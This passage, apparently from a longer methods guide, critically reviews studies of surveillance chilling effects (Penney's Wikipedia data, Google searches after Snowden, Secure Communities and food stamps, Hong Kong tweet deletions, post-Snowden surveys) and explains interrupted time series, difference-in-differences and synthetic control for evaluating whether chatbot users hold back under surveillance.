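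The burst inflated the baseline, but probably not by enough to explain the drop. Suppose the Boston bombing added 300,000 views in each of April and May. The first line would then be about 135,000 views too high by June, which is less than a fifth of the estimated fall. It would also rise too steeply, by about 11,000 views a month, or roughly a quarter of the prior trend. The burst therefore gives more reason to doubt the reversal of the trend than the drop itself.

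Penney replied that the ammonium nitrate article still showed the same pattern when he replaced its April figure with the average of the months on either side. He also noted that total views fell by 9 percent from April to May, as the news faded, but by 27 percent from May to July. These are good answers to the claim that the Boston bombing explains everything, but they do less to support the finding about the most sensitive topics. The Boston bombs were improvised explosive devices, and a bombing makes people look up the subjects that Penney's raters found most alarming. Views of those articles could therefore have fallen further because people were afraid to read them, or because they had already read them in April.

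The other complication is that the leaks came at the start of summer. Salzberg counted six summer months among the 15 from June 2013 onwards but only three among the 17 before. He ranked each article's months from quietest to busiest and found significantly fewer views in summer, though he admitted that the news in those months might be the reason. Penney's equation has no term for the season, so an ordinary summer dip would be counted as part of the drop.

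Penney answered that there is no reason to expect people to read about terrorism in spring but not in summer. But students might well do that, because an essay on a subject like Afghanistan is more often due in May than in July, and his own article cites a study in which 52 percent of college students said they used Wikipedia frequently. The school calendar might also explain why views of the articles on countries fell so much.

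He also pointed out that he had more data than the 12 months on each side that Wagner and colleagues recommend in a 2002 guide to the method. The extra data could have helped him adjust for the season, but he did not use it that way. Even if he had, his data included only one summer before the leaks, in 2012, and one summer is not enough to tell whether a dip is normal. Adjusting for the 15 percent fall across Wikipedia removes some of the seasonal effect, but only to the extent that people interested in terrorism take holidays at the same time as other readers.

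Daily counts might have shown whether the drop came from the leaks or from the end of the school year. The website that supplied Penney's data published daily counts. The first stories appeared on a Thursday, so a much sharper fall than usual that weekend would point to the leaks, whereas a slide that had started in late May would look more like the end of the school year. Monthly totals cannot distinguish these patterns because they combine the five days before the leaks with the rest of June.

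### Moving the date

Salzberg also ran the regression with the break in the wrong month, first May 2013 and then April, and still got a significant reversal of the trend both times. He concluded that the method could "prove" that the Boston Marathon bombing had caused the decline just as easily as that Snowden's disclosures had.

Penney responded by testing which break date gave the best predictions. For breaks in March, April, May and June, he left out one month at a time, refitted the lines and measured how far they missed the omitted month. June did best in 46 of 48 comparisons and was roughly level with May in the other two. Still, his printout for the 23 most sensitive articles shows a significant drop of 152,067 views for the false date in May (p = 0.021), compared with 224,931 for June (p = 0.001).

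Neither test provides strong evidence. If the real break is large, a break placed one month too early should usually be significant too, because almost all the months are still on the correct side of it. Salzberg's result is therefore less damaging than he suggests. Penney's test shows that views changed around June rather than in spring, but the start of summer could also produce that result.

A more useful false date would be June 2012, provided the data went back far enough to fit a trend before it. If views dropped by 20 percent that June too, a seasonal dip could explain the 2013 fall without the leak. An evaluator could also keep June 2013 as the date and run the regression on several thousand randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Penney's result would be unremarkable if a fifth of them dropped by 25 percent or more. If hardly any did, that would be much stronger evidence that the leak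 had an effect than a p-value from 32 monthly totals.

Two of Salzberg's other criticisms are weak. He found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and he thought this ruled out the leaks as the cause of their decline. But an article's busiest month often reflects one news story, and people can be scared away from a topic that peaked a year earlier. As Penney said, his model does not require a peak in May. Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell inside the 95 percent confidence band on Penney's graph. But that band shows where the line probably lies, so it need not contain 95 percent of the monthly totals.

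### Whether the fall lasted

Penney's most worrying claim is that the chill may be permanent, because views kept declining until his data ended in August 2014. From December 2013 onwards, monthly views of the terrorism articles were lower than in any comparable stretch of the study. This counts against critics who attribute the drop to summer, since a seasonal dip should have ended by December.

But other articles were losing readers as well. After June 2013, the second line for the 47 terrorism articles falls by about 1.1 percent of its starting level each month. The line for the security articles falls at the same rate, whether or not the UN and FBI articles are included, and the line for the infrastructure articles falls by 1.5 percent. These figures are rough, but they suggest that terrorism had become an ordinary topic that was slowly losing readers, like bridges and airports. The 30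 most sensitive articles lost readers somewhat faster, at about 1.8 percent a month.

The move to phones could explain much of this. If one desktop reader in a hundred switched to a phone each month, the 47 articles would lose about 23,000 desktop views a month, close to the 26,092 that Penney found. Because the switch was gradual, it would explain the later trend much better than a sudden drop in June.

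Salzberg thought the keywords, which date from 2011, were also out of date. From July 2015, the article on Syria averaged nearly 300,000 views a month and the one on the Islamic State more than 600,000, but neither was in the set. Penney replied that Salzberg had no evidence that the original topics were losing their appeal, and views had been rising up to June 2013. The problem is more obvious in one of Penney's comparison groups, the most popular articles. "Deaths in 2012" had about two million views a month during that year and almost none soon afterwards.

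To see whether readers came back, Salzberg added data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found that average views were about as high as in the best months before the leaks. But the two periods are not comparable because, as Penney pointed out, the newer counts include phones, which added over 100,000 views to the Hamas article alone in May 2018. The fear may have worn off. Sören Preibusch's 2015 study of Bing searches and the privacy browser Tor, which Penney's article describes, found that people changed their behaviour right after the leaks but that the change "faded quickly". That study ended in January 2014, so it doesn't show what happened in the longer term either.

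Views of the terrorism articles probably fell in June 2013 by more than Wikipedia's general decline can explain, perhaps by around 10 percent. Fear may have contributed, as may the summer, the aftermath of the Boston Marathon bombing and a change in the news, but these data cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence for a permanent chilling effect is much weaker.

### Planning a study of an AI system

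An evaluator with a chatbot's usage logs can avoid several of these problems, starting with the shortage of data. In Penney's regression for the 47 articles, the standard error of the immediate jump was 154,641 views. A drop must be nearly three times the standard error for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and here that is about 15 percent of May's views. The regression would usually have missed a fall of 5 percent, like the one Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found in Google searches for sensitive terms. Wagner and colleagues say that their rule of 12 months on each side does not come from a power calculation.

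Weekly or daily counts give more points, but not as much extra information as they seem to, because of autocorrelation. A simple model of it is

$$e_t = \rho\, e_{t-1} + u_t$$

where ρ is the share of one period's error that carries over to the next and u is new noise. For estimating an average, n such observations are worth roughly n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, then 32 months carry about as much information as 11. A regression that ignores this will usually report standard errors that are too small and find breaks that are not there. Analysts can test for the problem with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each error with the one before, and adjust the estimates with the Prais–Winsten method, as Penney did. His tests disagreed about whether the 47 articles had the problem at all. The sensible course is to report the results both ways, particularly when the correction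 changes a comparison group as much as it changed his.

Adjusting for the season requires several years of data, which few chatbots have. With only a year or two of data, the evaluator can measure sensitive questions as a share of all questions, which largely cancels out the effects of school holidays and growth in the number of users. This fails if students ask a different mix of questions from everyone else, or if news of the surveillance makes people stop using the chatbot altogether.

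Analysts should also check the data for errors before fitting a line. Salzberg noticed that the counts for "recruitment" and "fundamentalism" were identical in 30 of the 32 months, apparently because someone had pasted the same column twice. The mistake barely affected Penney's totals, but it could have mattered in a smaller dataset.

A preregistered plan can also name outcomes that the event should not affect. Suppose a court orders a chatbot company to hand over users' conversations, and questions about abortion fall the next week. Questions about cooking should stay level. If they fall by as much, the cause is more likely to be an outage or a public holiday. The evaluator should also list other events that month, including new versions of the model, price changes and launches by competitors. If a new model that refuses more medical questions came out in the same week as the court order,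 it could drive away the same users, and a regression on the totals could not separate the two effects.

Some chilling effects develop too gradually to leave a break in the data. The Snowden stories came out over many months, and most news about an AI system spreads more slowly than that. For example, users of a chatbot might gradually hear that the police can obtain their conversations, and each month another 1 percent of them might stop asking about drugs. If this began before the first month of data, the regression would include the whole loss in the normal trend, b₁. If it began halfway through the earlier period, the line fitted to that period would slope down too much, and the estimate of any later effect would be too small. Finding no effect in an interrupted time series is therefore weak evidence that nobody is holding back, unless people learned about the system suddenly and the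 evaluator knows when.

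## Natural experiments with comparison groups

When an event affects only some people, places or topics, researchers can use what happened to the others as the counterfactual, instead of extending the trend from before the event.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that a court orders a chatbot company to give police the conversations of users in one state. An evaluator counts weekly questions about abortion law there and in a neighbouring state, where no court has made such an order. These invented figures are questions per 100,000 users:

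| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the court order | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Neighbouring state | 180 | 165 | −15 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −35 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the order for all 50 lost questions. But the neighbouring state also lost 15, perhaps because abortion had left the news. If the first state would have lost 15 anyway, the order cost 35. In general, the estimate is

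$$\hat{\delta} = (\bar{Y}_{E,2} - \bar{Y}_{E,1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,2} - \bar{Y}_{C,1})$$

where E is the exposed group, C is the comparison group, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after the event.

The two groups can start at different levels. The method assumes only that, without the event, their averages would have changed by the same amount. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't check it directly, because they can't observe how the affected group would have changed without the event.

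The assumption also depends on how the evaluator measures change. Suppose questions fell from 200 to 150 in the exposed state and from 20 to 15 in a much smaller comparison group. Both fell by a quarter, so comparing percentages shows no effect from the order, but comparing counts shows a loss of 45 questions. When groups start at very different levels, an evaluator should choose between counts and percentages before seeing the results.

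The usual check is an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups separately for each period, including several before the event. The gap should stay roughly constant before the event and change only afterwards. This pattern is reassuring but not conclusive, because noisy data can hide a gap that was already drifting, and a second event could hit the exposed group in the same week. False event dates and questions that should frighten nobody are useful checks here too.

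### Google searches after Snowden

After the Snowden leaks, there was no unexposed neighboring state to serve as a comparison group, so Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared search terms instead of people. They tracked Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners throughout 2013.

The search terms came from three lists: the Department of Homeland Security's keywords, which Penney also used; terms that people at a start-up incubator in Massachusetts suggested as potentially embarrassing, such as "eating disorder"; and 50 supposedly neutral terms from Google's list of the top searches of 2013. Almost 6,000 workers on Mechanical Turk rated one term each, or about 20 per term. They rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the search was to get them into trouble with the US government, a close friend and others.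 "Pipe bomb" scored 4 for trouble with the government, and "agriculture" scored 1.05.

The regression in the second version, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), is a difference-in-differences with many terms and weeks:

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta\,(S_i \times A_t) + \gamma_i + \theta_j + \delta_t + e_{ijt}$$

Y is the search index for term i in country j in week t, S is the term's sensitivity, and A equals 1 after the leaks began and 0 before. The parameters γ, θ and δ account for each search term's usual popularity, each country's average level and anything that affected all searches in a given week. β is the extra change in searches for sensitive terms after the leaks began.

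People often quote two different results from this work. Tucker's note on the first version, published by Wittes (2014) as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gives a 5 percent fall in American searches for government-sensitive terms. The 2015 version gives a 10 percent fall across all eleven countries in searches for "high government trouble" terms, which raters scored above average for trouble with the government. A 2017 version extended the data to 41 countries.

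Even the 10 percent is approximate. The 2015 regression gives a fall of 2.07 index points, which is about 16 percent of the average index of 13.3. The 10 percent figure would be right if the sensitive terms had started at an average of about 20. The "above average" cut-off is also low, because the average rating was only 1.55, and "antiviral" was above it at 1.65. A second set of regressions uses the full ratings instead of the cut-off. In the United States, each extra point on the government-trouble rating was associated with a further fall of 2.2 index points.

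This study accounts for seasonal changes better than Penney's did. Marthews and Tucker ran the same regression on 2012 data, as if the leaks had happened on June 4 of that year, and found no significant change. They also repeated the 2013 analysis with only five weeks on each side of the leaks. That window excludes the Boston bombing in April, and the American estimate barely changed, from 2.2 points to 2.0.

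Their test for the effect of news is much weaker. They added the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week. The results did not change, and they concluded that the media had not driven the fall. But the number of stories is the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it could hardly have affected a comparison between terms. The estimates and their standard errors match the earlier ones to the last printed digit. In the American regression, the week terms already accounted for the variable, so it dropped out.

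#### The comparison terms

The 50 neutral terms are a more serious problem. Google published its list in December 2013, and a term could get onto it because of something that happened after June. "Royal baby", "government shutdown" and "iPhone 5s" are all on the list. Searches for such terms would have risen in the second half of the year whether or not anyone was afraid, and that rise would appear in the regression as a relative fall in sensitive searches. If these terms made up three in ten of the low-rated group and gained three index points on average, they would account for 0.9 of the 2.07 points. The 2012 test cannot detect this bias, because nobody picked the terms for their popularity in 2012. The ten-week window doesn't remove it either, since the film *Man of Steel*, another of the 50, opened eight days after the first leak.

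The bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. In the raw averages, searches for low-rated terms rose slightly and searches for high-rated terms fell noticeably. Still, Marthews and Tucker could easily have rerun the analysis without the 50 terms, and that would be the first thing to ask for in a replication.

Google Trends data add another difficulty because they show each term's share of all searches, scaled so that the highest point is 100, rather than the number of searches. A two-point drop could be half of the searches for a term that once had a huge spike, or almost none of the searches for a term with steady traffic. Evaluators need the number of suppressed searches to weigh the harm, but they can't calculate it from these data. A term's share can also fall because people search more for other things.

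The statistician Thomas Lumley raised a different objection in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014). Other privacy-sensitive searches had fallen similarly, so either the cause was something else, he wrote, or "people are worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn". The 2015 version partly answers his objection for the United States. When the regression includes ratings for both trouble with the government and trouble with a friend, the American fall follows the government ratings, and the coefficient for trouble with a friend is close to zero. The two ratings are correlated at 0.64, so separating their effects requires some trust in the model, but the pattern is what we would expect if people feared the government.

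Abroad, by contrast, searches fell more for each point of rated trouble with a friend than for each point of rated trouble with the government. Marthews and Tucker suggest that foreign users reacted instinctively to learning that searches were not private. This is possible, but an explanation that fits a fall in either category is harder to test. Comparing countries does not settle whether it is right, because the news had reached all eleven and Google had few users in some of them, including China and South Korea.

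In a later book chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker concluded that the debate could move on from whether surveillance chills behaviour to what to do about it. Their Google study does not justify that much confidence. It shows that American searches for alarming terms likely fell modestly, though the size of the fall is uncertain.

#### Interest in privacy

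If people were frightened, they might also have tried to protect themselves. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch looked for signs of this in Americans' Bing searches, web browsing and use of privacy software, and found little. In the week after the first stories, the share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, compared with a 1.5-point rise in the share searching for the "royal baby" on the day Prince George was born. Visits to web pages about privacy increased by 4 percent in the first week and then fell below their earlier level.

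Use of the privacy network Tor rose by up to 10 percent, or about 15,000 extra users, but only in the third to fifth weeks. Preibusch attributes the much larger growth that September to cybercriminals misusing the network, rather than to Snowden.

These results are compatible with those of Marthews and Tucker, because deciding not to look up pipe bombs takes no effort, while installing Tor or reading a privacy policy does. Preibusch measured interest in privacy and self-protection, and he had only three weeks of data from before the leaks. His study is therefore good evidence that attention faded, but weak evidence about whether avoidance did.

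Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo (2020), in *Chilling effects and the stock market response to the Snowden revelations*, treated traffic to DuckDuckGo as a sign of fear and concluded that a chilling effect existed, although the share prices of cybersecurity companies barely responded. But the extra traffic measures how much people switched search engines, not how much they stopped searching. DuckDuckGo had 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, so people who moved there could explain the fall in sensitive searches on Google only if they had made a very large share of those searches.

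### Speech laws in Germany and Hong Kong

Laws often affect people outside the jurisdictions where they apply. This weakens their apparent advantage over news stories, which have no border separating the people exposed from a comparison group.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in January 2018 and threatened social media platforms with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to delete illegal content. Critics expected platforms to delete lawful posts as well. Counter Extremism Project (2019) found no widespread deletion of lawful posts, with removal rates of 21.2 percent on Facebook and 10.8 percent on Twitter. These rates are reassuring about deletions, but they don't include posts that people decided not to write.

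Austria is a natural comparison because Austrians share a language with Germans but have their own laws. Hateful language on Twitter became less intense among German users than among comparable Austrian users. This looks more like deterrence than chilling. To detect chilling, an evaluator would have to run the same comparison on harsh but lawful opinions. Austrians are also partly exposed to the German law, since it covers any post that people in Germany can see, including posts written in Austria. Austrians who write for German readers therefore have some reason to be careful, and if they are, the comparison would understate the law's effect.

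For Hong Kong, the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison group. Besides counting new posts, Wang and Mayer took tweets from 2019 and checked in 2022 how many their authors had deleted, leaving out accounts that had since closed or gone private:

| Users | Share of 2019 tweets deleted | Hong Kong's excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 34.1% | |
| Random sample of Twitter | 15.0% | 19.1 |
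| Tokyo | 27.9% | 6.2 |
| New York | 28.6% | 5.5 |
| Taipei | 33.9% | 0.2 |

Hong Kong users were more than twice as likely to delete a tweet as users in the random sample, but about as likely as users in Taipei. (The paper's text puts the first difference at over 247 percent, but its table implies 127 percent.) Wang and Mayer suggest that Taiwanese users were also afraid, because the security law applies to speech outside Hong Kong and many of them may need to travel to China. If so, Taipei is another exposed group. But people in both cities may simply delete more tweets than the average user, as people in Tokyo and New York do.

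The deletion figures cannot separate these explanations because they compare Hong Kong with other cities but include no deletion rate for Hong Kong from before the law. Users could have deleted some of the 2019 tweets before anyone had heard of the law. The tables do allow a comparison by topic, which counts against fear as the explanation. By 2022, about 36 percent of Hong Kong's politically sensitive tweets had become inaccessible, compared with 56 percent of all its tweets. Sensitive tweets also survived better in the other three cities, but the gap was widest in Hong Kong. This does not rule out fear, since news organisations and committed activists may write many of the political tweets and rarely delete anything, but it makes the deletions much weaker evidence of fear than the fall in new political posts.

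Other evidence from Hong Kong is also mixed. In *Social media engagement against fear of restrictions and surveillance*, Mak, Koo and Rojas surveyed the same people before and shortly after the law came in. People who supported the pro-democracy and localist camps were more afraid than others, and the analysis links this fear to engagement on Facebook through privacy management, meaning how people control who sees what they share. A researcher who counts only public posts would mistake a frightened user who limits her posts to friends for one who has stopped posting.

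*After the Dust Settled* reports that more than 70 percent of online messages about the proposed law in June 2020 were supportive or neutral. If critics had been hiding their views, anonymous platforms should have had more criticism, but they showed the same pattern. Fewer people may have objected than outsiders assumed, or critics may not have trusted the anonymity. Comparing platforms can reveal hidden criticism only if users believe that one of them is safer.

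### Fingerprints and food stamps

The best natural experiments come from Secure Communities, an American immigration enforcement programme built on an automated database check. When police book someone into jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI. Under the programme, the FBI's computers began passing every set on to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with its records of foreign-born people. Immigration officers could then ask the jail to hold anyone they wanted to deport. Before this, officers had to screen prisoners by interviewing them, and did so in less than 15 percent of local jails and prisons.

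The programme started in October 2008 and did not cover the whole country until January 2013, partly because many jails lacked the right fingerprint scanners. For several years, researchers could therefore compare counties that had the system with counties that did not.

Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, asked whether Secure Communities, a federal immigration enforcement program, made people avoid food stamps and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a cash benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. They studied Hispanic citizens, who can't be deported but may live with a relative who is at risk of deportation. The application forms ask about everyone in the household. Almost all states promise not to share food stamp data with immigration officers, so any effect depends on whether people believe the promise.

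#### A third difference

The design adds a third difference to the usual two. Simply comparing Hispanic households before and after the system arrived would pick up the recession, which hit them harder than white households. Comparing them with white households in the same county fixes that only if the recession hit both equally. Alsan and Yang therefore also checked how the gap between Hispanic and white households changed in counties that were still waiting. These invented numbers show the calculation:

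| Change in share using food stamps (points) | Hispanic | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with the system | −1.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Counties still waiting | +1.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Triple difference | | | −2.1 |

Any other explanation would have to involve something that arrived in each county at the same time as the fingerprint system and affected Hispanic households but not white ones. Few events fit that description. As a further check, Alsan and Yang looked at Black households and found no significant change.

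Their main data came from 2,759 counties in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. They kept households headed by citizens without a high school diploma, because these were the most likely to need help and to know an undocumented immigrant. They dropped three states that resisted the system and the counties on the Mexican border, which got it first.

After the system arrived, the share of Hispanic households using food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points (about 10 percent), and the share receiving SSI fell by 1.6 points (30 percent). Neither share had been falling relative to that of white households in the years before. Alsan and Yang also assigned counties random false start dates 500 times, and the real estimates were larger than 98 percent of the false ones for food stamps and 96 percent for SSI.

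#### Staggered starts

With a staggered rollout, a standard regression can give misleading results because it uses counties that already have the system as comparisons for counties that are just getting it. Economists described this problem only around the time of this study. Suppose that fear lowers enrolment by one point in the first year and by another point every year after that. County A gets the system in 2009 and county B in 2011. Between 2010 and 2011, enrolment falls by one point in both, so comparing them shows no effect in B, although fear is reducing enrolment in both counties.

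This matters for Secure Communities because the effect seemed to grow. Four years after activation, food stamp use was down by 5.6 points and SSI by 3.8. To test for the problem, Alsan and Yang repeated the analysis using only comparison counties that were at least two years from activation, and also tried a newer estimator designed for staggered rollouts. Both gave results close to the originals. The four-year figures are less reliable because most counties got the system between 2010 and 2012, and by four years later no county was still without it to serve as a comparison.

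A second survey that follows the same families over time provides limited evidence. The estimated fall in food stamp use is 13.8 percentage points, but it is not statistically significant. Among Hispanic families who had received SSI before, the estimated fall is 112.9 points, which is impossible because a share cannot fall by more than 100. A linear regression on a small sample can produce such a result, which is a reason not to rely on the size of any estimate from this survey.

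#### Was it fear?

A fall in enrolment after a new enforcement system starts could have other causes. In Route Fifty's *Why Crackdown Fears May Keep Legal Immigrants From Food Stamps* (2018), one interviewee, Vaughan, said of falling enrolment: "It might not be fear. It might be fewer people." This is a good objection to raw enrolment counts, but it is weaker against Alsan and Yang, who measured the share of households using a benefit, which need not fall when people leave. They also found no significant change in migration, poverty or family size among Hispanic households.

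Besides frightening people, Secure Communities reduced employment. *The Labor Market Effects of Immigration Enforcement* (East, Hines and colleagues, 2020) used the same rollout and found declines among men who were probably undocumented and among citizens. Losing a job makes a family more likely to qualify for food stamps, so this effect should have raised enrolment and, if anything, hidden part of the fall.

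Frightened people may also lie in surveys about their enrolment, which would make it appear to drop when it hadn't. Four states publish food stamp records by race, and Alsan and Yang found that the gap between those records and the survey answers did not widen after activation. They could not run this check on SSI, where measured enrolment fell by a larger percentage, because no such records exist.

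The best evidence that fear caused the falls in enrolment is where they happened. In sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers, the system had roughly no effect on enrolment. Enrolment fell less in counties where more of the Hispanic population was Puerto Rican or Cuban, groups with little or no risk of deportation, and more where more Hispanic residents were noncitizens. Google searches about deportation rose by 25 percent once the system arrived, so people had noticed it. An explanation based on job losses or a lack of information would also have to account for all of these patterns.

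Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, used the rollout to study complaints to government safety regulators. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, complaints fell but injuries rose, so safer conditions cannot explain the fall in complaints. An evaluator should look for a second measure, like injuries in this study, whenever a fall in reports could mean either fewer problems or fewer people willing to report them.

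#### The public charge rule

Later research on benefits has focused on the public charge rule, under which officials can refuse a green card to an immigrant they expect to depend on public support. *Mixed Status Families and Immigrant Families with Children Continued Avoiding Safety* (2024) reports survey results for 2023. In mixed-status families, which can include both citizens and undocumented members, 23.6 percent of adults said that worries about green cards had led their family to avoid a benefit. The share was 11.5 percent in families of green card holders and citizens, and 6.6 percent in immigrant families where everyone was a citizen.

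The rule does not directly affect the last two groups, so they look like natural comparison groups. Subtracting the 6.6 percent leaves 17 points, which is correct if the 6.6 percent reflects careless answers. But some citizens may have avoided benefits because they were confused about whom the rule covered, in which case the 6.6 percent is part of the harm. The survey has no figures from before the rule, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. It also relies on people knowing their own reasons.

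### Falls that have nothing to do with fear

A well-designed comparison shows that an event caused a fall in an activity, but not that people stopped out of fear. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people asked far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where fewer people could use ChatGPT, and concluded that the chatbot had caused much of the decline.

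These programmers stopped posting questions publicly because they had found somewhere quicker to ask. Nobody thinks they were scared, so promising users more privacy would not bring the questions back. In the terms of the earlier breakdown, the loss is substitution for people who got a better answer and displacement for people who got a similar or worse one. It may still do harm, since other people can read a public answer but not a private chat.

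The regression would look the same whether people stopped out of fear or for convenience, so an evaluator needs evidence about the motive. If fear caused the fall, it should be larger for sensitive questions and for people with more to lose, and smaller where people feel protected. Sanctuary cities provide this last kind of evidence for Secure Communities. On Stack Overflow, embarrassing questions should have disappeared faster than ordinary ones if fear was the reason, while the questions that a chatbot answers well should have gone first if it was convenience.

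### When only one place gets the system

Secure Communities reached thousands of counties, but an AI system may start in a single city. Comparing that city with only one other is risky, because any two cities differ in many ways, and an analyst who tries several can pick the one that gives the most striking result.

The synthetic control method builds a comparison from a mixture of places. Suppose that one city's police start using AI to search camera footage, and an evaluator wants to know whether fewer people attend protests. A computer looks for weights on other cities, say 50 percent of one, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third, whose combined attendance matched the first city's in the years before. The same mixture then serves as the counterfactual. The estimated effect at time t is

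$$\hat{\delta}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j} w_j Y_{jt}$$

where Y₁ is attendance in the city with the system, the Yⱼ are attendance in the others, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1.

The match is meaningful only if it holds over a long period, because with a few months of data and many cities, some weighted average will fit by chance. The other cities must not have the system or be affected by it. The method also can't match a city that was always more extreme than the rest, such as a capital that always has the country's biggest protests, because every weighted average of other cities will be too low.

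To judge whether a result could be chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison city as if it had got the system. With 19 comparison cities, the city that actually got the system has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest fall even if the system had no effect. With nine, it is 1 in 10, so a study with few comparison cities cannot produce strong evidence however large the fall. Protests are also rare and uneven, so one big march in a comparison city could dominate the result.

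### When a system reaches everyone at once

A software company can change what it records for all its users overnight, and news of the change spreads just as widely. This leaves no unexposed users to serve as a comparison group, so the evaluator has to compare more exposed people with less exposed ones, or sensitive topics with mild ones. Both comparisons can mislead because the effect spills over to the less exposed people and the mild topics.

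If the comparison group also holds back, the estimate is too small. Let Δ be the true loss in the exposed group and s the size of the loss in the comparison group as a share of Δ. Then difference-in-differences gives

$$\hat{\Delta} = (1 - s)\,\Delta$$

Suppose a court order leads users in one state to ask 50 fewer questions and users in a neighboring state, who saw the same headlines, to ask 20 fewer. Comparing the two states gives an estimated loss of 30 questions in the first and none in the second, which misses 40 of the 70 lost questions.

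Such spillovers are common. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports "secondary chilling effects", in which people become more careful online after someone else in their social network receives a legal notice. The whole loss that Alsan and Yang measured is a spillover. A researcher studying noncitizens might well have chosen Hispanic citizens as the comparison group, since they live in the same places and face no deportation. That study would have subtracted the citizens' losses from the noncitizens' and underestimated the effect.

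Comparing topics can also make an estimate too large. Suppose 100 people each drop a question about how to join a banned protest, and 30 of them ask about the history of protest instead. If history questions are in the comparison set, the sensitive set loses 100 questions and the comparison set gains 30, so the estimated loss is 130. Penney's theory of conformity predicts this switch. But a user who becomes nervous about the chatbot as a whole may drop her mild questions too, which would make the estimate too small. Without following individual users, an evaluator cannot tell which error is larger.

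One partial remedy is to compare groups with different levels of exposure. Alsan and Yang did this when they checked whether enrolment fell further in counties with more noncitizens. An evaluator could compare regions where newspapers covered a surveillance story heavily with regions where they barely mentioned it. But this measures only the effect of the additional exposure. If questions fell by 10 percent where coverage was light and 16 percent where it was heavy, the evaluator can attribute 6 percentage points to the heavier coverage, provided that questions would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both sets of regions. The 10 percent fall common to both could be due to fear that everyone shared, or to the end of the school year.

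Testing for spillovers directly helps. Alsan and Yang added a measure of whether nearby counties had activated the fingerprint system, and it barely changed their estimates. Households seem to have reacted mainly to enforcement in their own county, so counties that had not yet activated the system were a fair comparison. Distance is less useful online, where users in different states read the same posts. An evaluator could instead ask a sample of users in the comparison group whether they have heard about the event. If half of them have, the estimate is probably too low.

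A company that plans to start scanning or storing conversations can avoid much of this difficulty by introducing the change one region at a time, in random order, and announcing it locally. It would need to start counting well before the first announcement, since users may react to the news weeks before the system is switched on. It should also delay the last regions long enough to see whether the effect grows, because once every region has the system, no comparison group remains.

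## Asking people what they avoid: surveys and indirect questions

Researchers can ask people in a survey why they avoid something, but they have to infer the reason from traffic counts or enrolment figures, which only show what people did. In October 2013, an American writer described giving up an idea for a book about civil defence in the Cold War. After reading about the NSA, the writer had wondered how it would look to google "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters". A search engine's records could not show that the writer had dropped the book. Surveys can also reach people who no longer appear in a company's logs because they closed their accounts.

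Most surveys measure how many people held back, not how many actions were lost. Someone who skipped one search all year counts the same as someone who gave up searching. If 11 percent of people avoid certain search terms, the number of searches may have fallen by far less than 11 percent. The results also depend on what people remember, what they are willing to admit and who replies.

### Writers and the public after Snowden

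The writer with the abandoned book belonged to PEN American Center, which campaigns for free expression. PEN surveyed its members four months after the first Snowden stories and published the results as *Chilling Effects*, a title Penney later used for his Wikipedia study. PEN's director emailed 6,570 members, and 528 completed the online questionnaire. PEN asked them whether, over "the past year or two", they had done or seriously considered doing any of several things "because you thought your communications might be monitored" by the government.

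| Action | Have done | Seriously considered |
|---|---|---|
| Curtailed or avoided social media | 28% | 12% |
| Avoided topics in personal calls or emails | 24% | 9% |
| Avoided writing or speaking on a topic | 16% | 11% |
| Avoided searches or websites that might look suspicious | 16% | 12% |
| Disguised their digital footprints | 13% | 11% |
| Declined to meet people the government might see as threats | 3% | 4% |

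The best-known result, the 28 percent, is about social media. It would include a novelist who stopped posting on Facebook but wrote exactly what she wanted. The 16 percent who avoided a topic in their writing or speaking are closer to what most people would call self-censorship.

*Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 475 adults from the general public, conducted in the winter of 2014–15 with a margin of error of 5.6 points. About 87 percent had heard at least a little about the surveillance programmes. Of those, 34 percent had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Fifteen percent used social media less, 14 percent spoke more in person, and 11 percent had avoided search terms that they thought might trigger scrutiny. Avoiding search terms was more common among people who had heard a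 lot about the programmes (16 percent) than among those who had heard a little (9 percent). This could be because hearing about the programmes made people afraid, or because people who were already worried followed the news more closely.

Pew Research Center's earlier survey, *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (2014), asked people how willing they would be to join a conversation about the surveillance programmes if the subject came up in various settings. According to IBTimes UK, the pollsters questioned 1,801 adults in August and September 2013. The survey found that 86 percent would discuss the subject in person, but only 42 percent of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it. A footnote in Penney's *Chilling Effects* misreports this as 86 percent being less willing to discuss it online than offline. The gap between 86 and 42 percent is weak evidence of fear of the government,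 because people have many reasons not to argue about politics in front of everyone they know.

### Which way the errors run

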